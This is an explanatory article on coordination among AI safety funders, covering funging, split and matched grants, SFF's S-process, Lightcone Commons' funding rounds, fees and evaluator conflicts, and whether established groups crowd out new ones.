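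Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on GiveWell's post, thought that Alice and Bob could do better than splitting the group's funding. They need separate second choices only if each trusts their own judgement over the other's. If they have similar values but know different things, they could share what they know. If Bob then learns enough about the training course to value it at 6 as well, one of them can fund the group and the other the course, and each gets 16 points.

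*Philanthropic coordination*, a wiki entry, describes a simpler problem that a conversation can also solve. Two donors each have $10,000 to give and like the same two charities, each of which can use only $10,000. If the donors choose at random, there is a 50% chance that they pick the same charity and leave the other with nothing. A phone call solves this because neither donor has a reason to hide their plans. In the giver's dilemma, the donor who speaks first may end up paying.

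### What honesty cost one donor

In 2014, a donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought the charity should raise at most $6.3 million that season, while the donor's limit was $8.3 million.

If GiveWell had fully accounted for the donor's planned $1 million gift, it would have directed $1 million less from other donors to the charity, which would have ended up with about $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had not mentioned the gift until everyone else had given, the charity would have raised about $7.3 million. GiveWell chose the midpoint and raised its target to $6.8 million, so the donor's $1 million increased the charity's total by about $500,000.

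Later that month, GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II* offered the same terms to anyone. A donor who thought a target was too low could email GiveWell, which would raise the target by half of their gift. GiveWell acknowledged that some donors might wait until it had given out its own funds, or not report their gifts, but it expected few to do so because it would eventually learn about the gifts anyway.

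GiveWell also decided against publishing frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, because donors might use them to cancel out one another's gifts. It planned to make an announcement only when a charity was sure to reach its maximum. Ali later suggested publishing a target for individual donors without revealing what GiveWell had recommended to Good Ventures, but GiveWell disliked that idea because it had promised to be transparent.

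### Good Ventures' options in 2015

By late 2015, Good Ventures could have given GiveWell's top charities anywhere from nothing to more than $100 million. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared several ways of choosing the amount.

Funging, from "fungible", means cutting one's own grant because another funder has given, so that the other's money in effect pays for something else. Good Ventures could have done this by waiting until February, seeing what individuals had given in December and filling the remaining gaps. With matching, it would have given a dollar for every dollar from individuals. Splitting meant committing in advance to a fair share of each gap and paying that amount whatever anyone else did. Good Ventures could also have funded every charity in full from the start.

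The table compares them for a project that needs $100,000 and has small donors who will give $30,000. The last row is a compromise that Ali discussed with GiveWell the following year, in which the large funder pays half the cost, waits for the small donors to give, and then pays half of what is left.

| Approach | Large funder pays | Project receives | What another $10,000 from small donors would add |
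|---|---|---|---|
| Full funging | $70,000 | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Splitting in half | $50,000 | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| Matching 1:1 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Funding in full | $100,000 | $100,000, if small donors go elsewhere | Nothing the project can use well |
| Splitting, then half the rest | $60,000 | $90,000 | $5,000 |

The approaches that guarantee the project its full $100,000 give small donors no reason to contribute, and the approach that rewards small donors most leaves the project with the least money. GiveWell said that, even in theory, it was hard to close important funding gaps and also give other donors good incentives. Another drawback of matching was that it let individuals decide how Good Ventures divided its money among the charities.

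GiveWell thought full funding would be a mistake because it would mean no longer recommending the charities to individuals, who were expected to give them tens of millions of dollars that year and perhaps far more later. Ali agreed that funging would put donors off, though perhaps not for a couple of years. He said that people in experiments take time to notice that their contributions have stopped mattering.

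GiveWell chose to split funding gaps between Good Ventures and other donors, except for the most valuable ones, which totaled $24.9 million. It wanted Good Ventures to fill those completely, even if that weakened other donors' incentives to give. GiveWell then added up all the gaps that were clearly better than giving cash to very poor people and would also suit individual donors. Half of that total was about $44.4 million. Because this was more than $24.9 million, GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures give this larger amount, with the money going to the best gaps first.

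GiveWell also said that other donors' incentives matter less when a project has no other likely supporters. Many early-stage projects are in that position. If only one grantmaker has heard of a researcher who needs $25,000, paying half and waiting for another funder would probably leave her short.

In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman argued that Good Ventures was so much larger than GiveWell's other donors that its fair share was probably over 80%, rather than half. He also asked why GiveWell should treat small donors as opponents in a bargaining game when they hadn't tried to take advantage of Good Ventures. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky replied that basing the share on current giving alone would have created the incentives GiveWell was trying to avoid. He expected individuals to give more over time and thought half was a reasonable guess at their long-run share.

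The policy lasted one season, and since 2016 Good Ventures has given to GiveWell's charities from a set budget that doesn't depend on the size of their funding gaps. But the idea of a fair share survived in grants to reduce existential risk. Karnofsky later said that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, sometimes estimated how much money from all sources could support an organisation, then covered a share of the organisation's budget equal to its own share of that money. That share was often about two-thirds. If Coefficient now supplies half to three-fifths of AI safety philanthropy, it would pay $150,000 to $180,000 of a $300,000 budget under the same method. Some joint grant rounds now use software to do a version of this calculation.

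### Splitting the same gap every year

Carl Shulman, a researcher then doing some consulting for GiveWell, pointed out that splitting a funding gap protects small donors only if each year's gap disappears at the end of the year. If the unfilled part carries over, the large donor will pay half of it the next year, so a small donor's gift this year will reduce what the large donor pays next year.

Suppose a large donor has promised to pay half of a charity's funding gap each year, and a small donor gives the charity $100. The next year's gap is $100 smaller, so the large donor gives $50 less. The year after that, the gap is still $50 smaller, so the large donor gives $25 less, and in the third year it gives $12.50 less. By then the large donor has kept its promise but cut its own giving by $87.50, so the small donor's gift has added only $12.50 to what the charity has received in total.

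In practice, some needs expire, such as a charity's need for money to distribute mosquito nets before the rainy season. If a fraction *d* of the unmet need expires each year, a $100 gift permanently adds 200*d*/(1 + *d*) dollars of funding. Shulman's figures were $18.18 when 10% expires, $40 at 25% and $66.67 at 50%.

Early-stage projects are probably at the high end of that range or beyond it. A researcher who can't pay her rent in March may have taken another job by September, leaving no funding gap for a later grant to fill. One reader of Shulman's argument added that a new organisation that gets more money in its first year will probably grow and need more in its second, so early gifts may attract later money. Shulman's objection is more serious for an established group that asks for roughly the same top-up every year.

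Shulman suggested that a large donor could pay half of only the new part of each year's funding gap, or subtract whatever it had left unfilled in earlier years. Either approach would make the promise to small donors more accurate, but some good projects would go unfunded for longer.

### The disputed $200,000

A second-hand complaint on a public forum started an argument about funging between Open Philanthropy and SFF, two large AI safety funders. According to the complaint, Open Philanthropy had promised a grant to an AI safety project, learned that SFF had also promised money, and cut its own grant by exactly that amount.

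The person who posted the complaint soon corrected it and apologised, after someone from the project anonymously supplied the actual order of events. The project was in active discussions with Open Philanthropy in late 2022 or early 2023 when it received $200,000 in speculation grants from SFF. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the lower of the project's proposed budgets, minus the $200,000. It had not promised any funding before SFF made the grants, so deducting them did not break a promise.

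The grantee could understand why Open Philanthropy didn't want to pay the full amount, but still had reservations about it letting SFF's money replace its own dollar for dollar without talking to SFF. This freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy's other priorities but nothing for SFF's. The grantee also regretted not making it clearer that SFF's grant was for the whole organisation, while Open Philanthropy's was for a particular programme. Open Philanthropy might have cut its grant by less if it had understood this.

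An Open Philanthropy employee replied to the original complaint that they couldn't identify the project and wanted to know more about the case. They agreed in general that a funder shouldn't agree to fund a project and then reduce its own grant by the full amount another grantmaker gives.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the practice from his own experience. Another grantmaker had given him part of the money he needed, so Open Philanthropy paid only the remainder, which he considered "extremely reasonable". He had asked for a salary for a fixed period of research, and more money wouldn't have made him work longer.

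Nanda also gave two broader arguments. A funder that approves the whole budget, on the understanding that it will pay less if someone else joins, can answer sooner than one that waits to hear from every other funder. Some projects also get worse with too much money. A grantmaker might like a project at $100,000 but expect it to grow too fast at $200,000, so a second $100,000 from another funder would turn a good grant into a harmful one.

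The two cases differ mainly in room for more funding. Nanda had none once his salary was paid, so a full reduction cost him nothing. The people running the anonymous project had at least one larger budget in mind and thought they could use the money. Open Philanthropy may have judged that the larger budget fell below its funding bar, which would justify paying for only the smaller one. But SFF's bar may have been lower, and SFF never got to say whether it wanted to pay for the extra work or just reduce Open Philanthropy's bill.

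Nanda himself saw that regular full funging could do harm, because applicants would have a reason to lie about their other funding and grantmakers a reason to avoid anything Open Philanthropy might support. He thought partial funging was probably better.

### Funding halfway

The partial version he had in mind came from Oliver Habryka, who had recommended grants for SFF. When Habryka and another funder with a similar budget disagreed about how much a project should get, each would pay half of their own preferred amount.

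Suppose funder A thinks a project should have $200,000 in total, and funder B thinks it should have $400,000. Each pays half the total it prefers, so A pays $100,000 and B pays $200,000. The project gets $300,000, halfway between the two preferred totals, and the funder that prefers the larger budget pays more.

The rule can also settle how much each funder gives when the second arrives late. Suppose the lower budget in the disputed case was $600,000 (an invented figure). Open Philanthropy is willing to fund the project up to that level, and SFF's $200,000 would bring it to $800,000. The midpoint is $700,000, so Open Philanthropy cuts its grant by $100,000. Half of SFF's money then pays for extra work at the project, and the other half in effect goes to Open Philanthropy's next choice. Habryka thought such a reduction was reasonable, but that full funging was bad and made fundraising very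 unpleasant.

Under this rule, a grantee can get less money when a second funder joins. If funder B alone had been interested in the first project, the project would have received B's preferred $400,000. Once A joins, it gets $300,000. An applicant who knows the rule therefore has a reason not to tell a keen funder about a less interested one.

Funders can game the rule too. If A claims to want the project to get nothing, A pays nothing and B still pays $200,000, which is the total A wanted. B can get its preferred total of $400,000 by claiming to want $600,000. The rule probably works best among a few grantmakers who deal with each other every year and would notice if one of them repeatedly misstated what it wanted.

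### When one funder may pay only half

Coefficient Giving reported in 2025 that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their funding to come from any one funder, such as Good Ventures. It said this could create an implicit match, in which each dollar from another donor leads Good Ventures to give about one more. It gave this as one reason outside donors could often find better opportunities than its own marginal grants.

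Suppose a group needs $2 million, has raised $600,000 elsewhere and won't let Coefficient supply more than half of its income. Coefficient is willing to give the remaining $1.4 million but can give only $600,000. If a new donor gives $100,000, Coefficient can give another $100,000, so the group gains $200,000. This continues until outside donors have given $1 million. The group is then fully funded, and further donations don't lead Coefficient to give more.

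If a large funder may supply at most two-thirds of a group's budget, each dollar from other funders lets it give up to two more, while a 40% limit lets it give up to about 67 cents more. This extra funding follows only if the large funder wants to give more than the limit allows and the group can use the money.

A funder's limit on its share of an organisation's budget is often flexible. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it typically avoided supplying more than half of an organisation's funding, and some donors took this to mean that it would match every dollar they gave. Karnofsky later said that it had only ever been nervous about going above half, that it did so for many organisations, and that its share was sometimes 95%. He explained that it was nervous because an organisation with one backer is always afraid of annoying it, which is bad for both. He believed that outside donations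 drew in some extra money, but less than a dollar for each dollar given.

If funders never paid more than half of a project's budget, many first grants would be impossible, because a founder with no other supporters couldn't raise the other half. Somebody has to be willing to cover the whole budget at the start, and the organisation can look for other funders once it has something to show them.

Funders also offer explicit matches, but a fund can miss out on part of the money if other donors give too little. In 2023 Open Philanthropy wanted two funds run by EA Funds to become more independent of it, so it replaced its fixed grants with a match. For six months it would add $2 for every $1 that others donated, up to $3.5 million per fund. The Long-Term Future Fund had used up its match by 21 December. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which paid for projects that support the effective altruism community,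 had drawn only $1.3 million, and its staff didn't expect to draw the full amount by the deadline at the end of January.

With a two-to-one match, the Long-Term Future Fund loses three dollars for every outside dollar it fails to raise. At the start, the fund estimated that it could spend $1 million a month on good projects but would get only $120,000 in donations and $240,000 from the match. Another $213,000 a month from the public, once matched, would have closed the gap. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other grantmaking projects in the same area. So donors who triggered the match increased the fund's income, but largely at the expense of something else Open Philanthropy considered worthwhile.

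The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced a similar option, the matching pledge, in its 2025 round. The pledge commits the round's funder to match outside donations at a set rate, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). In *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, SFF asks applicants to name the rate, the ordinary grant they want as a baseline, the amount they hope to have matched, and the date by which they must raise it.

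A pledge can also have a minimum. SFF offered a 1:1 match of up to $26,000 to Modeling Cooperation, a small team that builds software for studying competition between AI developers, but only if the team raised at least $10,000. If it had raised $9,000, another $1,000 would bring in $10,000 from SFF. The full match would keep the team going for seven months, so people could lose their jobs if the team missed the deadline.

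Larger organisations can spread this risk. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of FAR.AI's 2025 fundraising: Coefficient Giving, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which an association of leading AI companies supports. The money was to help FAR.AI grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team and train at least 20 fellows a year. FAR.AI said having several funders would protect its independence and help it survive changes in funding.

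How much protection several funders provide depends on how much each pays, which FAR.AI hasn't published. Five funders paying a fifth each would offer real protection, but if one pays 80%, the group still depends on that one. Schmidt Sciences gave only about $10 million to all AI safety work in 2025, so Coefficient may well have supplied a large part of the total.

Arranging shared funding also takes time. A few months of negotiation among five funders costs little relative to a $30 million budget, but a single phone call between two grantmakers about a $3,200 rapid grant could use up a noticeable part of what splitting the grant would save. For a grant that small, it makes more sense for whoever reads the application first to fund all of it.

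## How do joint grant rounds split the cost?

Eight funders with hundreds of applications can't settle each shared grant with a phone call, as two funders could. A joint grant round gives them a shared pool of applications, a group of people to evaluate them, and software that splits the cost. SFF has run such rounds for years, and Lightcone Commons opened its own in 2026. By Manifund's figures, the two will give about $109 million this year, or roughly 6% of AI safety philanthropy.

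### The S-process, step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises rounds for funders, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, and invites about a dozen evaluators, called recommenders. In its S-Process (the S stands for "simulation"), participants can try out different ways of delegating the money and see where it would go, according to the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

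Applicants fill in one form. Evaluators read the applications and, for each project they assess, draw a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good they expect the next dollar to do at each level of funding. The table below simplifies the curves of two invented evaluators, Ruth and Owen, to steps of $50,000.

| Next $50,000 | Value to Ruth | Value to Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Research group, first step | 10 | 4 |
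| Research group, second step | 6 | 3 |
| Research group, third step | 2 | 1 |
| Training course, first step | 8 | 9 |
| Training course, second step | 3 | 7 |
| Training course, third step | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the funder lets Ruth and Owen each direct $100,000. If they gave separately, Ruth would pay for the first step of both projects and Owen would put everything into the course. The course would get $150,000, although neither of them sees much value in its last $50,000.

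In the S-process, the evaluators take turns, each funding the unfunded step they value most. Ruth starts with the research group and Owen with the course. By Ruth's second turn, Owen has already funded the course's first step. She values its next step at only 3, so she funds the group's second step, which she values at 6. Owen then funds the course's second step. Each project gets $100,000, and both evaluators prefer this to what would have happened if they had funded separately. The real software uses much smaller steps.

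Evaluators also write notes and argue in meetings, and they can redraw their curves until the last meeting ends. If Ruth knows that the course's best teacher is about to leave, she can tell Owen, and he can lower his numbers before they move any money.

The funder expresses how far it trusts each evaluator through another set of curves, which show how much it values letting each evaluator direct the next dollar. With only $150,000 to give, a funder who relied entirely on Ruth would send $100,000 to the group and $50,000 to the course. A funder who relied entirely on Owen would send $50,000 to the group and $100,000 to the course.

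SFF's 2024 account also describes a "synthetic mean" recommender, an artificial evaluator whose valuations average those of the real ones. Suppose we add a $50,000 project that Ruth rates 8 and Owen rates 0. When the two take turns, Ruth funds it on her second turn. Its average rating is 4, just below the 4.5 for the research group's second step, so it gets nothing when the same $200,000 is divided using the synthetic mean. A funder who relies heavily on the mean will therefore favour projects that everybody quite likes over those with one passionate supporter. This probably hurts new projects most, since often only one evaluator knows the founder.

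The curves usually continue past the point where the money runs out, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can rerun the simulation with a larger budget, as it did after its $34.92 million round in 2025. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the results so that other donors can continue funding from where Tallinn stopped.

### Funding orders at Lightcone Commons

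Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, helped develop SFF's software and ran Lightspeed Grants, an earlier attempt at a faster round. Its *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes a programme with about five evaluators, Tallinn as the main funder, and an application that should take one to two hours. Lightcone Commons opens the same kind of process to anyone who gives away $100,000 or more a year.

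Participants submit a funding order. An evaluator might put a research group first until the next dollar to it would do only as much good as the first dollar to a training course. The evaluator would then fund both until the next dollar to either would do only as much good as the first dollar to a third project, and so on until the money runs out. Funders can rank projects themselves, rank evaluators whose judgement they want to follow, or do both.

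When several funders want to support the same project, they split the amount they agree on in proportion to their budgets for the round. Suppose one funder has $6 million and wants a project to get $100,000, while another has $2 million and wants it to get $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Each has paid $75,000, which is 1.25% of the larger budget and 3.75% of the smaller one.

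Under Habryka's older rule, in which each funder pays half of the total it prefers, the same project would get only $125,000. Lightcone Commons funds it up to the highest total that any funder wants and can afford, so an applicant no longer has a reason to hide a keen funder from a lukewarm one.

This also means a project needs only one supporter. Funders and evaluators in Lightcone Commons cannot block each other's grants, even if most of them consider a project harmful. That leaves Lightcone Commons open to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everybody.

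In *Apply*, Lightcone Commons asks applicants not to submit two plans that they couldn't carry out together, because different funders might each pay for one of them.

### Free-riding on a shared project

Suppose the larger funder wants the project but leaves it off its list of projects to fund. The smaller funder still wants the project to get $150,000, and pays the full amount if its budget is large enough.

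| | Larger funder pays | Smaller funder pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both list the project | $75,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Only the smaller funder lists it | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Only the larger funder lists it | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The larger funder saves $75,000 and the project loses nothing, which is the giver's dilemma again. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* acknowledges that while investors want to be first into a good company, donors want to be last, because other donors' money leaves them more for their own favourites. The smaller funder has less to gain from the same tactic, since the project would lose $50,000 that no one else wanted to give.

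Evaluators are supposed to rank projects as if they were the only funder in the round. An evaluator who does this honestly won't leave out a good project because another funder will pay for it, but nobody can check whether a ranking is honest.

By default, all funders and evaluators on the platform can see the evaluators' funding orders, so they can ask why a well-known group with obvious merits is missing from one. But this openness also helps free-riders, who can look up which projects have other supporters and use the platform's simulator to see what would happen if they didn't contribute.

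The timing of the final decisions is a better safeguard. When one funder changes its budget or order at the end of a round, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone has approved their own grants. In the example, the smaller funder would see its bill double to $150,000 and could cut its offer back to $25,000. The larger funder would then have to rejoin or leave the project underfunded. If the funders keep changing their offers in response to each other, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder. After the round closes, funders have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons bars anyone who doesn't from all later rounds.

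Funders who plan to return also have a reputation to protect. Participants in SFF's rounds have kept to a norm against gaming the system, and they exclude people who try. If the larger funder leaves out a project once, that proves little, because it may honestly think the project is weak. A funder that repeatedly leaves out projects it praises elsewhere would be much easier to spot, so repeated rounds probably do more than the software to keep participants honest.

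Splitting by budget has another weakness that is harder to police. The $6 million funder could go outside the platform to make $4 million of grants that no other funder wants. With $2 million left in the round, it would pay half of the shared $100,000 instead of three-quarters. It would save $25,000 on that project alone, plus the platform's fees on the $4 million.

A funder can end up in this position without meaning to cheat. Lightcone Commons' tentative list for its first round had eight funders and about $24.3 million. If all eight had wanted the same $100,000 project, Tallinn would have paid about $41,000, Dustin Moskovitz about $21,000, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, the smallest funder, about $400. Moskovitz's share is based on the $5 million he planned to bring to the round. It leaves out the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit this year, most of which is his. If the rule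 counted that money too, he would pay nearly all of the $100,000.

The members of a joint round can agree on how to share a cost, but they can't stop Coefficient or any other outside funder from giving less in response, even when the same person supplies the money for both the round and the outside funder.

### Grants before the round

SFF makes speculation grants for founders who can't wait months for a decision. About 40 people, called speculators, make these grants from combined budgets of $16 million to $20 million, around three times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in a good year.

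Anyone who completes the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) application form automatically applies for a speculation grant too. According to SFF, one speculator can approve the grant, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators, who may stay anonymous.

If the round later supports a project that a speculator has already funded, it repays the speculator's budget. Suppose a speculator gives a new group $50,000 in May and the round recommends $200,000 in September. The first $50,000 goes back to the speculator's budget, and the group receives the other $150,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had to account for this overlap when it totaled its 2023 round, because Lightspeed Grants had recommended money for some projects that speculators had already paid.

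Lightcone Commons has a similar system of direct grants. Funders can invite anyone to be a direct grantor, and they decide whether to review each grant personally, have staff check it against a checklist, or let the money go out at once. The first dollars that the next round assigns to the project repay the grantor. Lightcone Commons limited direct grants in its first round, but it eventually wants to get some money to most of its successful applicants within one to two weeks.

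Both systems suit early-stage projects because one person who knows the founder can act on that knowledge without persuading a committee. They also insure applicants against rejection. A researcher can leave her job before the round's funders decide, since she already has a few months' pay.

The more of a speculator's spending the rounds repay, the more grants the speculator can make. Suppose two speculators each have $400,000, make $50,000 grants and get no top-ups. One funds safe choices, and the rounds repay 80% of her spending, so she can make 40 grants totaling $2 million before her budget runs out. The other prefers long shots and is repaid only 20%, so he can make 10 grants totaling $500,000. Each ends up with $400,000 in unrepaid grants, but she has also given $1.6 million early to projects that the rounds later supported, compared with his $100,000.

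A speculator who wants to keep making grants has a reason to choose projects they expect the evaluators to like, although projects that only the speculator believes in may need the money more. Lightcone Commons tries to correct for this by encouraging funders to repay part of a grant that narrowly missed the cut, and to give more to grantors whose choices turned out well.

At SFF, a speculation grant is also the normal way into the round. Over 95% of the applications evaluators assessed in past rounds had one. Evaluators can add an application without a grant, but rarely do. For the 2026 main round, speculators had until 6 May, two weeks after applications closed, to admit a project by giving it a grant. An unknown founder needed to persuade only one of about 40 speculators, which is a fairly low bar, but that speculator had to read the application before the deadline.

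SFF also requires nonprofit applicants to have charity status or a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and manages money for them. A researcher working alone must find a sponsor before applying. Lightcone Commons offers to arrange sponsorship for individuals whose work counts as charitable, so it is easier for a beginner than SFF.

Neither is much help to the beginner in Bangalore. Lightcone Commons considers it almost impossible to send grants to India or Russia. One reader in India suggested paying researchers there under a contract for services, which Indian law treats differently from a foreign donation. Habryka thought this might be easier and promised to look into it.

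### SFF's 2026 main round

SFF planned three tracks for its 2026 main round. It expected to give $10 million to $20 million through the Main Track, which had places for six recommenders. The Freedom Track was for work against concentrations of power, and the Fairness Track was for uses of AI that help disempowered people. SFF expected to give $2 million to $4 million through each of these two tracks, and each had places for three recommenders. Recommenders in every track could assess every eligible application.

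The three estimates add up to between $14 million and $28 million. Manifund's bulletin reports an actual total of $64 million, more than twice the top of that range. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced the round, Tallinn was its only funder. Moskovitz later supplied $29 million, but this explains only part of the increase, because Tallinn's $35 million was more than SFF had expected to give in all three tracks.

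The extra money probably helped applicants a great deal, but the review process was already under strain. Recommenders had more than 200 applications to consider, even after speculators had filtered them. SFF expects recommenders to spend about 30 hours on a round and to skim every application that has a speculation grant, which leaves about nine minutes for each one if they do nothing else. At least one recommender spent well over the expected time and still found it impossible to keep so many projects in mind at once.

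With 12 recommenders working 30 hours each, the round would have allocated almost $180,000 per hour of evaluation. The true figure is lower because some people worked longer and speculators had already done part of the checking. A 2021 round gave out only $9.6 million, so the total has grown nearly sevenfold, while the expected hours have not kept pace. Some of the evaluators' precise-looking curves must rest on very little reading.

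SFF can also withdraw a grant after recommending it. It planned to send the money between its September announcement and the end of the year, which left time to withdraw the grant to the researcher whose public statements it found objectionable. A founder with an SFF recommendation would be wise to wait for the money before making commitments such as signing a lease.

### Lightcone Commons' first round

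Habryka expected Lightcone Commons' first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others contributed at least as much. The other seven funders on the tentative list accounted for about $14.3 million, including $5 million from Moskovitz. Without him, they would have been about $700,000 short of the $10 million Tallinn required.

Applications closed on 23 August, and grant recommendations were planned for 23 October at the latest. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had chosen its grants and published a report on them. Manifund estimates that the grants totaled $45 million, which would make this round, like SFF's, about twice its expected size.

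The platform has also attracted funders who would struggle to run a grant programme alone. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes a plan to use it for very small grants. Harms manages a fund for research on corrigible AI systems, which accept correction from people, and had given out $75,000 in prizes by the end of September. Ought, a nonprofit, sponsors a separate fund with its own application page on the platform, Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Applications submitted there also enter the ordinary round, so applicants can apply to both with one form.

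Lightcone Commons has dropped several of SFF's requirements. Applicants don't need an early grant to compete on equal terms, and evaluators can skip meetings and ignore subjects they don't know. These changes should reduce the overload that SFF's recommenders faced, but an unusual project outside all the evaluators' interests may get only an initial screening. SFF, by contrast, has tried to make sure that at least one evaluator investigates every eligible application.

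It has also stopped giving matching pledges special treatment. Evaluators now judge whether a match would bring in money that the project wouldn't otherwise get. One reader pointed out that it would be odd to count Moskovitz's money at Coefficient as a match for his money at Lightcone Commons, since no new donor would have joined.

### Waiting time, hours and fees

SFF's applicants waited 161 days between the deadline and the results. Lightcone Commons aimed for 61 days, with payment about a month later. It originally planned a round every three months. After a reader complained about the wait, Habryka said he hoped to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. That would still be slower than BlueDot's five-day rapid grants, though Lightcone Commons can give far more.

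SFF moves late applications to its next round. Because a round takes six to eight months, someone who applies a day late could wait more than a year for a full decision. In the meantime, a speculation grant is the only quick funding available from SFF.

Lightcone Commons tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of preparation and another 20 to 30 hours each round. A funder who brings a trusted evaluator may need only two or three hours, and one who chooses among unfamiliar evaluators needs about ten. Picking projects directly takes a funder about 50 hours. Much of the platform's appeal to busy donors is the time they save by delegating, but delegating works only if they choose their evaluators well.

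Funders pay 5% on top of their grants: 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. In the earlier example, the $150,000 project would cost the two funders another $7,500 between them. On $45 million of grants the full fee would be $2.25 million, though Lightcone Commons gives large funders a discount.

An evaluator who directs $3 million earns $60,000. If they spend only the minimum 60 to 80 hours on a first round, that is $750 to $1,000 an hour. High pay may be worthwhile because good judges of AI safety projects are scarce. The fee is the same whichever projects the evaluator chooses, but it grows with the amount funders entrust to them, regardless of how the grants turn out. Evaluators therefore have a more direct financial incentive to persuade funders than to choose good grants.

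### Who chooses the evaluators?

SFF draws up its list of recommenders with its funders. At Lightcone Commons, a funder can bring an evaluator, and Habryka personally selects the others. He is also an evaluator, and his staff give each application an initial rating of one to five stars, which evaluators see before they read the application.

The first seven evaluators that Lightcone Commons announced included Habryka; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Nate Soares, its president; and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. Soares and Mowshowitz were also recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025. An applicant whom SFF turns down may therefore be evaluated by some of the same people at Lightcone Commons, so the two rounds are not independent chances at funding.

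People who know the field well enough to judge it usually work in it too. In December, *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) included both Mowshowitz's update on Lightcone Commons and a letter seeking $650,000 for Balsa Research, a policy group he helps to raise money for. He did this openly, and nothing suggests that he directed any of the round's money to Balsa. But a funder who follows an evaluator's advice needs to know which applicants are the evaluator's colleagues, friends or employers.

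The simplest remedy is for funders to bring in evaluators from outside this circle. Lightcone Commons allows this, and each new evaluator backed by a funder gives unfamiliar projects another chance, because a project needs only one supporter. SFF's separate tracks similarly reserve places for people with different priorities. Neither method helps much if new donors, too busy to look for their own evaluators, choose from the existing list.

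## Do established organisations crowd out newcomers?

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving announced two large renewals. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress, will get $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years.

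The hypothetical researcher who wants to detect hidden reasoning in AI models works on a subject close to Redwood's. Redwood's grant could leave her worse off in four ways. Coefficient might have less money left for her, and its staff might spend time on Redwood that they would have spent on her proposal. Redwood might hire the engineer she wanted to hire. Or a grantmaker might turn her down because Redwood already works on the problem.

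Crowding out means one organisation or funder causing another to get, or give, less than it otherwise would. But established groups also train founders, vouch for them and handle their paperwork, so a new founder might be better off with Redwood around.

### The 2023 case for more organisations

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) guessed that the field had two to 20 times as many suitable people as places for them. The low figure counted people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high one included people who would need up to six months and a decent mentor. Hobbhahn had just started Apollo Research and was turning away applicants he thought somebody in the field should employ. He based the guess on that hiring round and on the people he had seen other organisations reject.

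He doubted that existing groups could grow fast enough to employ them. The field then had perhaps 100 to 500 full-time researchers, whereas the Manhattan Project had employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo space programme about 400,000. He thought that if making AI safe is a task of that size, and powerful AI might arrive by 2033, the field should grow tenfold every two years. A handful of existing groups might grow that much in four years, but probably not in two.

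Hobbhahn also thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new groups collapsed, because many of their staff would otherwise have had no job in the field and could take their new skills elsewhere. He wanted funders to offer a "starter package" of $250,000 to $500,000, enough for five people to try working together for six months.

Some readers disagreed about whether more organisations would help. One had assumed that existing groups should expand, since they already have managers and accounts, but changed their mind after talking to people who worked at them. Large groups are slow to change direction, and one team's bad reputation can hurt the others. Another reader feared that more independent groups would mean more leaks of dangerous information, more accidental help to AI developers and more chances for somebody to act rashly. This reader wanted new teams to work inside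 existing organisations, under their full control.

Hobbhahn suggested that a group without its own research plan could spend a year repeating or extending other people's work. A third reader objected that this would push newcomers towards subjects that already had plenty of attention. The objection is a serious problem for Hobbhahn's argument, because Redwood can more easily crowd out a group that copies it.

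Hobbhahn admitted he was biased because he had just founded an organisation himself. He named two junior researchers whose ideas he would have backed with more than $500,000 for a year. One was Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which later found funders. The other led research at Cadenza Labs, a group that formed during the MATS training programme and was still looking for money when Hobbhahn wrote.

### How renewals used up one grantmaker's time

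Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, replied to Hobbhahn that the funder wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that a new organisation wouldn't necessarily find it easy to get a grant. She was the only person there who worked mainly on grants for technical research. She had spent her first few months on applicants affected by the collapse of FTX. Since then, she had spent much of her time maintaining and renewing existing grants and handling proposals that Open Philanthropy's advisers had referred to her. She had held off inviting applications because she couldn't have kept up with them.

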